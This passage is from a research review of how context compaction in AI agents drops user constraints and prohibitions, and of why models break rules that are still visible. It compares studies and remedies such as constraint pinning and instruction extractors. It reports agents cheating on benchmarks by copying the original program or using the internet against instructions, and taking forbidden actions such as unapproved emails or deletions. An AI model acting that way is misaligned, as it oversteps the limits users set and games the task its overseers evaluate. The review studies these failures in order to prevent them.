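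Claude Sonnet 5 checked every summary for each rule. One of the researchers also labelled 110 summaries without seeing the model's labels, and the two agreed closely. When they disagreed, the model had usually found a rule that the researcher had not, so the losses below are probably slightly too low.

| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
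|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Claude mostly followed the prompt's request to keep constraints, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out nine rules in ten.

Averaged over the models, the first summary in a run was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93, the fifteenth 2.41 and the thirtieth 2.65. Rules probably disappear as a run goes on, because the agent writes each summary from the previous one, but these averages overstate how quickly. With compaction at 160,000 tokens, Claude averaged about 5 compactions per run and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28, so the later averages come mostly from the models that dropped the most rules from the start.

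The summaries often left out the three rules, but this doesn't show that they lost those rules more often than other instructions. The check didn't count how often the same summaries left out anything else, such as the instruction to supply a build script.

The three rules do allow one small comparison. Two of them are prohibitions, and the third, that the work be original, is mainly a requirement. All three are in the same message, so their positions are closely matched. In an appendix, Salle and colleagues give counts for 1,660 summaries from runs in which the agent had not cheated before its first compaction:

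| Rule | Summaries that dropped it |
|---|---|
| Do not copy the original program | 1,277 (77%) |
| Do not use the internet | 1,309 (79%) |
| Write an original implementation | 1,354 (82%) |

The requirement did slightly worse than the prohibitions, which doesn't support the idea that summaries drop prohibitions first. But the evidence is weak, because there were only three rules and the requirement also forbids the agent from wrapping the original program in new code.

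### Instructions from real users

The same researchers also studied ordinary work using SWE-chat, a collection of coding sessions between people and agents. They sampled 44 sessions that included a compaction. Claude Sonnet 5 listed 269 constraints that users had stated before the compaction and that still applied, sorted them into seven kinds, and checked whether the next summary preserved each one.

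The summaries kept 81% of the constraints. The table gives the losses by kind, with 95% confidence intervals. The paper doesn't state the number of exclusions, but 14 of 38 is the only count that fits its other figures.

| Kind of constraint | Lost | Share lost | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature requirements (what to build) | 6 of 96 | 6% | 3–13% |
| Process instructions (how to work) | 14 of 39 | 36% | 23–52% |
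| Scope exclusions (what to leave alone) | 14 of 38 | 37% | 23–53% |
| The other four kinds | 17 of 96 | 18% | 11–27% |
| All constraints | 51 of 269 | 19% | 15–24% |

The other four kinds are exact values, rules about structure, named tools or sources, and preferences about style.

The result depends on only about a dozen exclusions. The summaries dropped 14 of the 38, but would have dropped two or three if they had lost exclusions at the same rate as features.

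The same counts give these ratios of loss rates:

| Comparison | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusions to features | 5.9 | 2.4–14.2 |
| Process instructions to features | 5.7 | 2.4–13.9 |
| Exclusions to all other constraints | 2.3 | 1.4–3.8 |
| Exclusions to process instructions | 1.0 | 0.6–1.9 |

The gap between exclusions and features is unlikely to be due to chance, but "six times" overstates the problem because summaries kept features unusually well. Exclusions disappeared at a little over twice the rate of everything else that users asked for.

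The uncertainty is also larger than these intervals suggest, because they treat the 269 constraints as independent. Each session had about six constraints on average, and one poor summary could have dropped several at once.

The verdicts also depend somewhat on the judge. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 24.5% of the same constraints to be missing, compared with 19% under the first judge. The two models agreed on 239 of the 269 constraints. Under the second judge, features still had the lowest loss rate, and process instructions and exclusions still had rates well above average, but process instructions were now lost more often than exclusions.

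### Categories that mix "do" and "don't"

These categories don't separate prohibitions from requirements. Scope exclusions include both "only modify X and Y" and "don't touch X". Process instructions include neutral requests, such as splitting the work into a to-do list, as well as "pause for review between phases", which restrains the agent, and "proceed autonomously", which gives it more freedom. An agent that lost "proceed autonomously" would become more cautious.

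Summaries did not lose exclusions more often than process instructions, which suggests that they don't drop instructions because they forbid something. The interval is wide, though, and the real loss rate for exclusions could be anywhere from about half to nearly double the rate for process instructions. Results from Wang and colleagues also suggest that prohibitions are not dropped for being prohibitions, since the instructions their summarizers kept least often were requirements about working methods.

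A more natural reading is that summaries focus on what the work produces and neglect instructions about how to do it, which include most restrictions. That would still be a serious fault in a summarizer, but a prompt that asked only for prohibitions would not fix it, because it would miss instructions like "always run the tests before you commit", which can matter just as much.

### Why features survive

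According to Salle and colleagues, the pattern occurs because the agent can recover the features from its files, but not an instruction like "don't touch the login page".

There is good independent evidence that files preserve an agent's progress. *CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) interrupted successful coding runs partway through and had an agent finish the job. In some tests the agent got only the task and a set of files, without the history or a summary. The table shows how often the agent succeeded. The last column gives the average result for summaries written by twelve models.

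| Point of interruption | Original files, no summary | Files as the first agent left them, no summary | Files as left, with summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the way | 49% | 67% | 64% |
| 50% | 36% | 58% | 73% |
| 75% | 16% | 72% | 86% |

When the agent was interrupted three-quarters of the way through, the saved files alone raised the success rate by 56 percentage points, and the summary added another 14. In web research, by contrast, success with a summary fell from 53% for early interruptions to 35% for late ones, because the evidence the agent had gathered existed mainly in its history.

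Chen and colleagues always gave the agent the original task instructions word for word, so their results can't show how often summaries lose prohibitions.

Forgetting a feature does little damage because it can be recovered from the files. But that doesn't explain why summaries of the real sessions mentioned 94% of the features, since the judge saw only the summaries.

A simpler explanation is that a summary reports what the agent did. The judge counted a constraint as kept if the summary stated or clearly implied it. If a user asks for a warning when an upload is too large, the line "Added a warning for large uploads" preserves that request, even if the summarizer was only recording progress. Obeying "don't touch the login page" leaves no action to report. A plain account of the work would therefore keep most features and lose most exclusions, even if the summarizer gave both equal weight.

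Timing could also favour features. A constraint counted only if it applied to the task under way when compaction began or the user had stated it as a general rule. A feature would usually qualify as part of the current task, so the user had probably requested it fairly recently, while a general rule could date from the start of the session. Salle and colleagues did not match the kinds of constraint by position, which made a large difference in the tests by Wang and colleagues.

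The researchers also tried saving the full history to a file and telling the agent where to find it. This did not raise scores on any benchmark. In principle the agent could recover every instruction from the file, but it would first need some sign that one was missing.

### Did the missing rules lead to cheating?

Cheating could be a cause of the losses as well as a result. As Salle and colleagues point out, an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little reason to repeat it in a summary. Their main text reports that cheating began before the first compaction. The appendix shows that this was true of Claude but not of the two GPT models. It counts the ProgramBench runs in which each model broke a rule, by when the first violation happened:

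| First violation | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first compaction | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Later, with the rule missing from the summary | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| Later, with the rule still in the summary | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Unclear | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In runs of about 1,400 steps, Claude typically broke a rule within about the first 30, while it still had the full instructions, so lost rules can't explain those early violations. Early cheating also can't explain why the GPT models' summaries dropped so many rules, because those models had rarely cheated by then.

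The GPT models' summaries omitted rules so often that most violations would have followed an omission even if omissions had no effect, so the timing alone doesn't show that the summaries caused them. A better test is whether agents broke a rule more often after a summary that omitted it than after one that kept it. Excluding runs with early cheating, agents broke an omitted rule before the next compaction in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) and a retained rule in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%). This difference could easily be chance (p = 0.33). All 26 violations involved the internet rule.

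The results from the real sessions were similar. When a constraint became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 it had kept (19%), a difference that could also be due to chance. Six dropped exclusions became relevant, and agents violated none of them. Half of all the dropped constraints never became relevant again.

This is a much weaker link than Chen found, probably because Chen's sessions all ended with a request for the forbidden action, while a programming agent may work for hours without a reason to use the internet.

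Salle and colleagues also rescored their runs on ProgramBench and PostTrainBench, giving zero to any run that broke a rule. The unadjusted scores stayed within 0.07 of the average for each task, regardless of the number of compactions. The adjusted scores fell from 0.03 below average with no compactions to 0.28 below with 32 or more. Longer runs have more compactions, but they also give the model more time to break a rule, so the summaries may not have caused the drop.

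### The missing comparison of "always" and "never"

Several other studies come close to a matched test. In *Facts as First Class Objects*, Zahn and Chana (2026) stated 20 project decisions once each in an 88-turn conversation, then summarized it repeatedly. None were missing after the first summary, 37% were missing after the second, and 53% after the third. The losses included a client's veto of the Redis database, a contact person, and the number of times to retry a failed request. This mixture doesn't suggest that prohibitions were especially vulnerable, although the paper gives no separate loss rate for them.

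Zahn and Chana also measured the loss of ordinary facts, which most studies of compaction omit. After Claude shortened 2,000 drug-testing results about 37-fold, it could answer only 40% of questions about them. After a 31-fold cut, 46% of the project decisions survived. The two texts were very different, and 2,000 numbers are much harder to summarize. Even so, these results don't suggest that summaries lose decisions and vetoes before facts.

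Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Missing Boundary* that a progress summary can preserve the task but leave out critical negative constraints. When a forbidden action was available, agents took it in 87% of trials if the summary lacked the constraints and in none if it included them. But the researchers removed the constraints on purpose, so their experiment shows what can happen when constraints are missing, not how often summarizers omit them. Chen let models choose what to drop, but tested only rules that forbid or limit something, so the study can't compare them with requirements.

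The invented restrictions that Chu found in summaries seem to stem partly from a vague sentence in the agents' standing instructions: "Some actions need approval." When Chu replaced it with a sentence explaining where requirements come from, the share of summaries with invented restrictions fell from 1.8% to 0.3% on a set of new tasks.

A proper test would need two sets of paired instructions. In the first set, the instructions in each pair would have the same meaning but different wording, such as "Always ask before emailing a customer" and "Never email a customer without asking". If summaries kept the "always" version more often, negative wording would be the problem. In the second set, the instructions in each pair would have nearly the same wording but opposite meanings, such as "Always copy the client on reports" and "Never copy the client on reports". If summaries kept the "always"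 version more often here, that would suggest that instructions are more likely to be lost when they prohibit something.

Each instruction would have to appear once, at the same place in the same history. The history should also contain no reports sent after the instruction, because only an agent that obeys the "always" version leaves examples for the summarizer to find. At the loss rates in the real coding sessions, estimating the ratio to within about 20% would take roughly 400 instructions of each kind, and the sessions supplied only 38 exclusions.

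## When a prohibition is kept but not obeyed

Models sometimes break prohibitions that are still in their context, and how often seems to depend more on the rule than on the length of the conversation. In one test, a model broke a ban on bullet points in 80% of its reports by turn 25, but never broke a ban on the word "however" in the same reports. Agents with short histories almost always obeyed visible rules about actions such as emailing outsiders. So few of the violations that followed short summaries happened because a model ignored a rule it could see.

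### Eight rules in a long conversation

In 4,416 trials, Gamage asked 12 models to investigate a fault in a web application. On the second turn, the model read a policy file containing eight formatting rules. Scripted prompts then kept the investigation going until turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, when the user asked for a detailed incident report. A program checked that report against every rule. The conversations never exceeded about 35,000 tokens, and the policy stayed in the context throughout.

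The paper breaks down results by rule for only four of the models. Gemma 4 followed all eight rules every time unless the researcher added extra text. The table shows how often the other three followed each rule at turns 5 and 25, also without extra text.

| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Nemotron 120B | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 43% → 87% | 47% → 33% |
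| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 77% → 63% | 60% → 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 93% |
| No headings | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay and requirements persist. But the paper's main figure, a fall from 73% to 33% by turn 16, comes from one rule in one model. The ban on bullet points was the only prohibition that all three models often broke.

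The results are different when averaged over all the rules and all six depths. Mistral followed requirements more often than prohibitions (99% versus 82%), as Gamage's theory predicts. But Nemotron followed prohibitions more often than requirements (91% versus 84%), as did Qwen (85% versus 79%).

Gamage nevertheless reports a statistical test in which all three models violated prohibitions more often than requirements. The test may have counted trials in which a model violated any rule of a given type, which would make prohibitions look worse because there were five of them and only three requirements.

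For the other eight models, the paper reports only how often each one broke at least one rule, not which type of rule it broke. GPT-4o broke at least one in 87% to 100% of trials at every depth, including turn 5, so the length of the conversation can hardly be the cause.

### Why bullet points but not "however"

Gamage rated the bullet-point ban and the incident-number requirement as equally hard, and argues that difficulty therefore can't explain the gap between them. Those ratings were a matter of judgement, though. The requirement fit the model's habits, because an incident report would normally include the number, but the ban went against them, because a request for a clear technical summary with a full timeline invites a bulleted list.

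*Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) reports that models followed more than 99% of coding rules that matched their usual way of writing code, but did about 9 percentage points worse on rules that conflicted with it. The paper suggests that "use X" is easier to follow than "do not use Y", because the second requires the model to suppress something it has already started to favour.

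If that's right, models will follow prohibitions poorly in practice even if they have no special difficulty with the word "not", because people usually forbid things that a model would otherwise do.

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured the strength of the habit directly. The test used 2,500 fill-in-the-blank questions, such as "The capital of France is ___", and a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Rana first measured the probability, P, that the model would give the expected word. The model then got the same question with an instruction not to use that word, and answered it 16 times. The chance of a violation roughly followed this curve:

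chance of using the forbidden word = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76P))

A word with a P of 0.1 has about a 6% chance of appearing despite the ban, and one with a P of 0.9 has about a 39% chance. The model actually used the forbidden word 5% of the time when P was below 0.2 and 44% of the time when it was 0.8 or more. Individual questions varied widely around the curve.

These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. The model had to answer in one word and was forbidden to use the best one, so obeying the ban meant giving a worse answer, whereas a model told not to use bullet points can obey and still answer well.

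Naming the forbidden word can also make the model more likely to use it. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of the questions where the model went on to use it, and in 13% of those where it didn't. Rana suggests wording such as "do not mention any cities" instead of "do not say Paris", but did not test it.

### Attention dilution

Gamage blames attention dilution, in which the rule gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the context grows. Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools to some trials as extra text. The average context at turn 5 was 2,639 tokens without them and 12,623 with them. If a model spread its attention evenly, a 150-token policy would get 5.7% of it in the shorter context and 1.2% in the longer one.

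If the dilution hypothesis is correct, the extra text should make models break the bullet-point ban more often. The table shows how often two models obeyed the ban.

| Turn | Mistral, no extra text | Mistral, extra text | Qwen, no extra text | Qwen, extra text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| 10 | 53% | 53% | 37% | 7% |
| 13 | 37% | 37% | 30% | 13% |
| 16 | 33% | 43% | 27% | 7% |
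| 20 | 27% | 33% | 20% | 3% |
| 25 | 20% | 20% | 10% | 7% |

Qwen's results fit the prediction, but Mistral's mostly don't. The extra 10,000 tokens lowered Mistral's compliance only at turn 5. At later turns, it obeyed the ban as often with the extra text as without it, or slightly more often, so the amount of text alone doesn't explain the later decline in its compliance.

Gamage also replaced the cloud tools with neutral descriptions that were slightly longer, but only for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The neutral text did less damage. Gamage attributes 62% of the effect in Gemini, and all of it in Llama, to the subject of the tool descriptions. So dilution can't depend only on the number of tokens, although task-related text might compete for attention more strongly than filler.

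Gamage had no access to the models' attention weights. Rana did, and found that attention to the instruction was almost the same whether or not the model obeyed. For the most strongly expected words, the forbidden word in the instruction received 1.2% of the attention when the model obeyed and 1.1% when it disobeyed. "Do not" received 0.6% in both cases. A model can evidently break a ban while attending to it about as much as usual. Rana's prompts were very short, however, so attention could still fade over 25 turns.

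### Copying its own earlier responses

The rival explanation is that a model copies its own earlier responses, which contain visible examples of following a requirement but not of obeying a prohibition.

Nemotron's results support this. Its use of the incident number rose from 37% at turn 5 to 100% at turn 25, even as the rule requiring it moved further back. Dilution predicts a decline. Qwen's trouble with the audit tag could be the same process in reverse, because a model that leaves out the tag early builds up a history of responses without it.

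Gamage's design can't separate the two explanations, because each turn adds both more text and another response to copy. Gamage proposes testing models late in a conversation in which their earlier responses followed every rule.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran that kind of experiment on a different task. They gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as a new word arrived each turn. Then they replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Any drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 with an error-free history was due to length, and any further drop as the share of errors rose was due to the model's own apparent mistakes.

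They found both effects. Very large models, such as DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, but too got worse as the history filled with errors. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Removing the earlier answers also helped models that didn't reason first.

A running total isn't a prohibition, but the same method would be easy to apply to one. A researcher could take Mistral's conversations at turn 25, rewrite its bulleted lists as paragraphs, and ask for the report again. If Mistral then obeyed the ban about as often as at turn 5, copying would be the main cause. The results for Qwen3 also suggest that models may be less prone to the problem if they reason before answering.

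### Restating the rule

Gamage's abstract states that repeating the rules in time restores compliance, but the paper reports no trials in which anyone repeated them. The claim is a prediction from the dilution theory. If copying is the cause instead, a reminder may help less, because the old bulleted lists stay in the conversation.

The recommended timing is also too generous. Gamage defines "safe turn depth" as the point where compliance falls below 50%, and puts it at 10.6 turns for Mistral and 7.1 for Qwen. A model that breaks a rule half the time is not safe in the ordinary sense. The Qwen figure also matches only the trials without extra text. With the tool descriptions added, Qwen obeyed the bullet-point ban only 10% of the time by turn 5.

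### How a model can register "not" and still ignore it

Two studies from 2026 examined what happens inside models when a question contains a negation. Neither tested standing rules, but both help explain how an instruction can affect a model internally without changing what it does.

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) asked eight models pairs of questions such as "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?" When a model got the ordinary question right, it gave the same answer to the negated question 37% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 40% of cases and GPT-5.6 Luna in 52%.

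People don't normally ask what is not the capital of Spain, so a person might assume a typing error and answer "Madrid". Yoon and colleagues screened the questions for grammar and clarity but deliberately allowed unnatural ones. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how often a model would ignore "not" in a sensible instruction.

A model could arrive at a correct answer, such as "Paris", in two ways:

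- **Suppression:** The model makes cities in general more likely, then makes "Madrid" less likely.
- **Construction:** The model combines "not" with "the capital of Spain" into a single representation, which then makes cities that fit the description more likely.

*How Language Models Process Negation* tested small open models on prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" and found signs of construction in more than 80% of the examples and of suppression in more than 30%.

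Adding "not" shifted the models towards the right answer in 95% to 98% of cases, but they ranked it above the wrong one in only 45% to 58%. The researchers trace many of the errors to the later layers' attention heads, which move information between words. These heads follow a shortcut from "amphibian" to "frog" regardless of the "not". Switching off attention in the later layers raised accuracy to between 64% and 69%. The models were still wrong about a third of the time, so the shortcut can't be the only problem.

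Yoon and colleagues attribute more of the failure to weakness in the correction itself. In Gemma 3 12B, the model they studied most closely, "not" weakened the attention heads that use "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid", kept the information that the answer should be a city, and activated neurons that favour a particular replacement, such as "Paris". When the model repeated its original answer, the same changes occurred, but more weakly. One head's attention to words like "Spain" fell from 36% to 9% when the model changed its answer, and from 38% to 17% when it didn't.

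The choice of replacement also depended too little on what the question excluded. If a model's usual replacement is "Paris", the same tendency can lead to a wrong answer when someone asks what is not the capital of France. Gemma changed its answer 53% of the time when its original answer differed from its usual replacement, and 34% when they were the same.

Models also repeated an answer more often when they were more confident in it. Rana similarly found that banning a word worked worst for the words the model most expected. In both cases the negation had an effect, but often not enough to overcome a strong preference.

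Yoon and colleagues trained Gemma to make a larger correction when it was more confident. After the training, it changed its answer 97% of the time on the kind of question used in training, up from 58%, and 85% of the time on other kinds, up from 47%. Its scores on general tests barely fell.

### When visible rules are obeyed

Models obey many visible rules far more reliably than these results might suggest. None of the seven agents Chen tested broke a workplace rule that was still in the agent's full history. When Wang and colleagues placed a constraint directly before the question, models chose the compliant answer 94% to 98% of the time on average.

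Shorter contexts are only part of the reason. At turn 5, without extra text, Gamage's conversations averaged 2,639 tokens, yet Mistral broke the bullet-point ban in 27% of its reports. Chen's GLM agent never broke a rule in a history more than twice as long.

The type of rule is a more likely explanation, although the two studies also used different models. Chen's agents faced one obvious decision, such as whether to email an outsider. In Gamage's test, the model had to avoid bullet points on every line of a long report, with no reminder in the final request. A ban on disclosing passwords could resemble Chen's case if someone asks for a password, or Gamage's if a password appears in a file the model is summarizing.

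### Telling deletion from disregard

To find out why an agent broke a rule, a researcher can make the same request under three conditions. In the first, the agent has the full history with the rule present. In the second, it has a shortened history with the rule removed. In the third, it has the same shortened history with the rule restored. The pattern of violations points to the cause:

| Rule present | Rule removed | Rule restored | Likely explanation |
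|---|---|---|---|
| Few | Many | Few | Shortening deleted the rule |
| Many | Many | Many | The model disregards the rule |
| Many | Many | Few | The rule was too far back, or too easy to overlook |
| Few | Many | Many | Shortening also changed something else, such as the task |
| Few | Few | Few | The model wouldn't have done it anyway |

Chen's experiment with GLM fits the first row. Gamage's dilution theory predicts the third row for the bullet-point ban, and a strong enough habit would produce the second.

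When violations are common without the rule, a simple calculation estimates how many are due to its absence:

share due to absence = (violations with rule removed − violations with rule restored) / violations with rule removed

The figure for GLM is (60 − 0)/60, or 100%. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, 13 of 100 sessions still broke the restated rule, so the figure is (30 − 13)/30, or 57%.

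The second figure may overestimate the harm done by deletion. Wang and colleagues restated the rule in the user's next message, where it was much more prominent than at the start of a 100,000-token history, so its new position may explain some of the improvement. They could have tested this by giving another group of agents both the full history and the same reminder. If those agents also behaved better than agents with the full history alone, position would account for part of the gain.

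Restoring any instruction might also make an agent more careful in general. Adding an unrelated rule of the same length to the shortened history would test this. If "Write dates in full" reduced unapproved deletions as much as "Don't act until I tell you to", the content of the missing rule would not explain the reduction.

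## What it costs to protect restrictions, and where protection fails

Protecting a restriction adds little overhead once the software has identified which words to protect. In one study, copying a rule back after each summary added about 47 tokens and cut violations from 30% to 0%. In another, a small model that collected users' instructions as they arrived kept more than 90% of them. Finding the rules is harder, especially when nobody phrased them as instructions, and a model can still break a rule that the software has kept.

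### Copying rules back word for word

Chen calls this method constraint pinning. It has four steps:

1. The software that runs the agent copies each rule into a separate store.
2. When the history gets too long, a model summarizes it as usual.
3. The software adds the stored rules to the summary, word for word.
4. It checks that the shortened history still contains every stored rule.

Each copy of a pinned rule comes from the store, not the previous summary, so repeated compactions can't gradually degrade it. None of the seven models broke a pinned rule in 189 trials, although a sample of that size can't rule out a true violation rate of 1% or 2%. Pinning also prevented violations under all four compaction strategies Chen compared, including the one that keeps only recent turns.

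The 47 tokens are less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history. An agent resends them at every step, which adds only about 23,500 tokens over 500 steps.

A prominent rule could make an agent too cautious, so Chen also tested seven permitted requests that resembled forbidden ones, such as emailing a colleague or buying something under the spending limit. Three models completed 99% of these with the rule pinned and 90% with the rule in its original place in the full history. The difference was about seven trials out of 84, so pinning at least did no harm. Pinning also worked when the software pinned the relevant rule among 15 unrelated ones. It was less reliable when later text claimed the authority to lift the rule, because models can't always distinguish a genuine change of policy from a false one.

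Putting the rule in the system message worked equally well, but ordinary users often can't edit that message. Marking outside text as untrusted did not help, because a label on other text can't restore a rule that the summary has dropped. The violation rate was 43%, compared with 40% with no protection.

Chen's results show only what happens once the software has the right rule. Each test session stated one clear policy near the start, and Chen gives no error rate for finding rules in an ordinary conversation. Like token whitelists for the cache and stopword lists that exempt "not", pinning requires someone to decide in advance what to protect.

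### A small model that looks for instructions

Wang and colleagues automated that decision. After every user message, a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, checks for instructions that should last. Its input also includes the assistant's previous message, to help it interpret requests like "do that going forward", and the list of instructions already saved, to avoid duplicates.

The prompt has the model check whether the instruction would still hold if the user asked an unrelated question several turns later. If the answer is unclear, the model discards the instruction. Otherwise it writes a one-sentence version and adds it to the list. At compaction, the software puts the whole list after the summary.

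The list contained 94% of the test instructions for tool use, 95% for research and 90% for chat. With the list attached, models chose the compliant answer 93.4% to 96.3% of the time, up from about 54% with the summaries alone.

The extractor is fast because it skips the agent's messages and tool results. Processing a 100,000-token research history with one user message took 0.03 seconds. Chats of the same length, with an average of 257 user messages, took 12.93 seconds, or about 0.05 seconds per message. In use, that time would be spread over the conversation.

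Because the extractor reads only the user's messages, it would also miss rules from anywhere else, such as a company policy that the agent read from a file.

The test was also fairly easy. Wang and colleagues wrote the 15 instructions themselves and by default introduced them with "For the rest of this session", which almost gives the extractor the answer to the question in its prompt. They report no extractor results for the 126 constraints from real software requests, and they don't report running the extractor in their inbox experiment. "Don't act until I tell you to" might have been a hard case, because the user said it as part of a single job and the extractor is prompted to ignore instructions for the current task.

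The extractor kept 97% of preferences but 88% of constraints on actions, and only 83% of action constraints in chats. Action constraints include waiting for approval and not sending emails, so the extractor did worst on the type of instruction whose loss could do the most damage.

Wang and colleagues also don't report how many instructions the extractor saved by mistake. A list full of expired formatting requests could make an agent perform worse, and measuring retention and compliance wouldn't show this.

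### Asking the summarizer to keep constraints

A remedy that uses fewer resources, described earlier, is to add a sentence to the summarizing prompt asking for every lasting constraint. The table compares this remedy with the extractor in the long chats. The extractor's figures are averages over several compactors.

| What the model received | Constraints kept | Compliant answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss summary, ordinary prompt | 1% | 55% |
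| gpt-oss summary, prompt asking for constraints | 25% | 66% |
| Qwen3 summary, ordinary prompt | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3 summary, prompt asking for constraints | 38% | 71% |
| Summary plus the extractor's list | 90% | 93% |

The model chose the compliant answer 51% of the time when the history contained no constraint, so even the better prompt recovered less than half of the possible improvement.

Extracting an instruction is easier than preserving it in a summary. The extractor processes each message as it arrives and keeps instructions in a list that doesn't share the summary's space. The summarizer has to find one sentence among 100,000 tokens and fit it into a summary of a few hundred.

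But these chats were the hardest histories in the study, and the models were open and of moderate size. With the Pi prompt, GPT-5.4-mini did as well as the extractor in research histories, though not in chats. A better prompt is worth having, but a developer would need to test it on the kind of conversation the agent will have.

### Turning text into commitments

*Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments* (Trukhina and Vashkelis, 2026) proposes a more ambitious method, in which software would convert a conversation into commitments, meaning anything whose loss could make a later answer wrong. These include goals, decisions and preferences as well as restrictions.

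The software turns each commitment into a structured record. For "no external libraries", the subject is "external libraries", the property is "allowed" and the value is "false". The record also includes how binding the commitment is, what it applies to, where the user said it, a confidence level and how much harm losing it would do.

This format makes a deleted negation easier to detect. The software looks for words such as "no", "never", "without" and "avoid", and stores the negation as a value. After shortening the text, it converts the result back into records and compares them with the originals. If "libraries allowed" has changed from false to true, the comparison exposes the reversal. When a check fails or the software's confidence is low, it can restore the original wording. Text flagged as relevant to safety always keeps its original wording.

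The word list would miss restrictions like "Change only these two files", so a model would have to recognize those from their meaning. Trukhina and Vashkelis accept that extraction is the main bottleneck, since no format can preserve a rule that the software failed to detect.

So far this is mostly a proposal. The two researchers tried it on five short prompts and conversations, each with 12 to 15 important commitments. They chose the commitments, wrote every shortened version and scored the results themselves.

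| Format | Change in length | Commitments kept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prose summary | 68% shorter | 61% |
| Structured prose | 24% shorter | 100% |
| Their notation | 22% shorter | 100% |
| A more abbreviated notation | 42% shorter | 94% |
| JSON, a standard data format | 29% longer | 100% |

Trukhina and Vashkelis warn that the perfect scores are not independent evidence. They describe a fairer test, in which a model without access to the original reconstructs the commitments. They leave that test, and tests against deliberate interference, for later work.

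Carefully structured prose did as well as the new notation. The paper says the notation is slightly more compact on average, but by its own counts the notation took 71 tokens and the prose 66. If anything helped, it was listing each commitment separately. The cuts were also very light. An agent's summary may be more than a hundred times shorter than its history, and a format that saves a quarter of the length can't shorten text that much without leaving out most commitments.

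### Checking a summary against what the agent does next

Whoever writes a summary has to guess what the agent will need. *Slipstream* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to check that guess by letting the agent continue with its full history while another copy of the model writes the summary. By the time the summary is ready, the agent has usually taken two to four more steps without seeing it.

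A judge, also a language model, then compares the summary with those steps. It checks whether the summary contains the facts and constraints the agent just relied on, and whether it supports the same plan. If not, the system repairs the summary before the agent uses it. The judge rejected 1% to 3.5% of summaries in web research and 5% to 8.5% in programming.

The researchers tested Slipstream with two models on both kinds of task. Success rates were 1.3 to 8.8 percentage points higher than with ordinary compaction, and tasks took 11% to 40% less time because the agent no longer had to wait for summaries. When they removed the judge in one set of programming tests, the improvement in success disappeared but most of the time savings remained.

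In one reported failure, an agent had to remove calls to a function from one file and leave another file alone. The summary's instruction was to remove the function everywhere, so the agent changed both files and the program broke. Slipstream should catch this kind of error, because an agent with the full history would have said that the second file had to stay unchanged.

Slipstream is less suited to standing prohibitions. It justifies its short window with the finding that, in programming, 88% of the summary errors that affected the agent did so within three steps. But a missing "never email a customer without approval" has no effect until there is a reason to email a customer, which may be hundreds of steps later. Unless the agent mentions the rule in the next few steps, the judge has no basis for flagging its absence. The system would be checking whether the agent can carry on, which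 is much the same standard that critics blame for losing restrictions. Task success doesn't show whether standing rules survived either, and the study did not measure how many did.

### What commercial software preserves

Commercial tools let developers build some of this protection, but mostly don't provide it automatically. Anthropic lets developers keep the latest turns word for word while Claude summarizes the older ones. That protects a recent instruction but not one from the start of a long session. Developers can also pause after compaction and insert messages containing pinned rules before Claude continues.

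Writing a new summarizing prompt is risky because it replaces Anthropic's default prompt instead of adding to it. The customer service example in *Automatic context compaction* (Navid, 2025), an Anthropic guide, lists completed tickets, progress and next steps as things to summarize, but not constraints. A developer who copied it would be relying on the model to keep any rules without being told to. Another sample prompt in the guide does list the user's constraints and preferences. UK AISI's testing tool avoids the problem by adding a developer's instructions to its default prompt.

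In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, whether a rule survives compaction depends on which file it is in. Anthropic's documentation advises putting any rule that must survive in the project's main instruction file. Rules that apply only to certain paths, or that are in a subfolder's instruction file, enter the message history when Claude opens a relevant file, and compaction summarizes them along with everything else there. A rule such as "don't edit these files" is therefore less likely to survive in the instruction file of the folder it applies to than in the main one.

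OpenAI's system is harder to inspect. According to an April 2026 version of OpenAI's compaction guide, the software returns an encrypted item that carries forward "key prior state and reasoning" and isn't meant for people to read. It may also keep some earlier messages, but the guide doesn't specify which. Developers can't check the encrypted item for a missing rule, so their practical options are to test the agent's behaviour or send the rule again.

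Chen reports that Microsoft's Agent Framework preserves system messages during compaction. This protects rules the developer wrote in those messages, but not rules in users' messages or in documents the agent has read.

### Caveats, exceptions and expired rules

Pinning works only for a rule that someone can quote. Chen excludes implicit constraints, such as a preference the user never stated but showed by correcting the agent several times.

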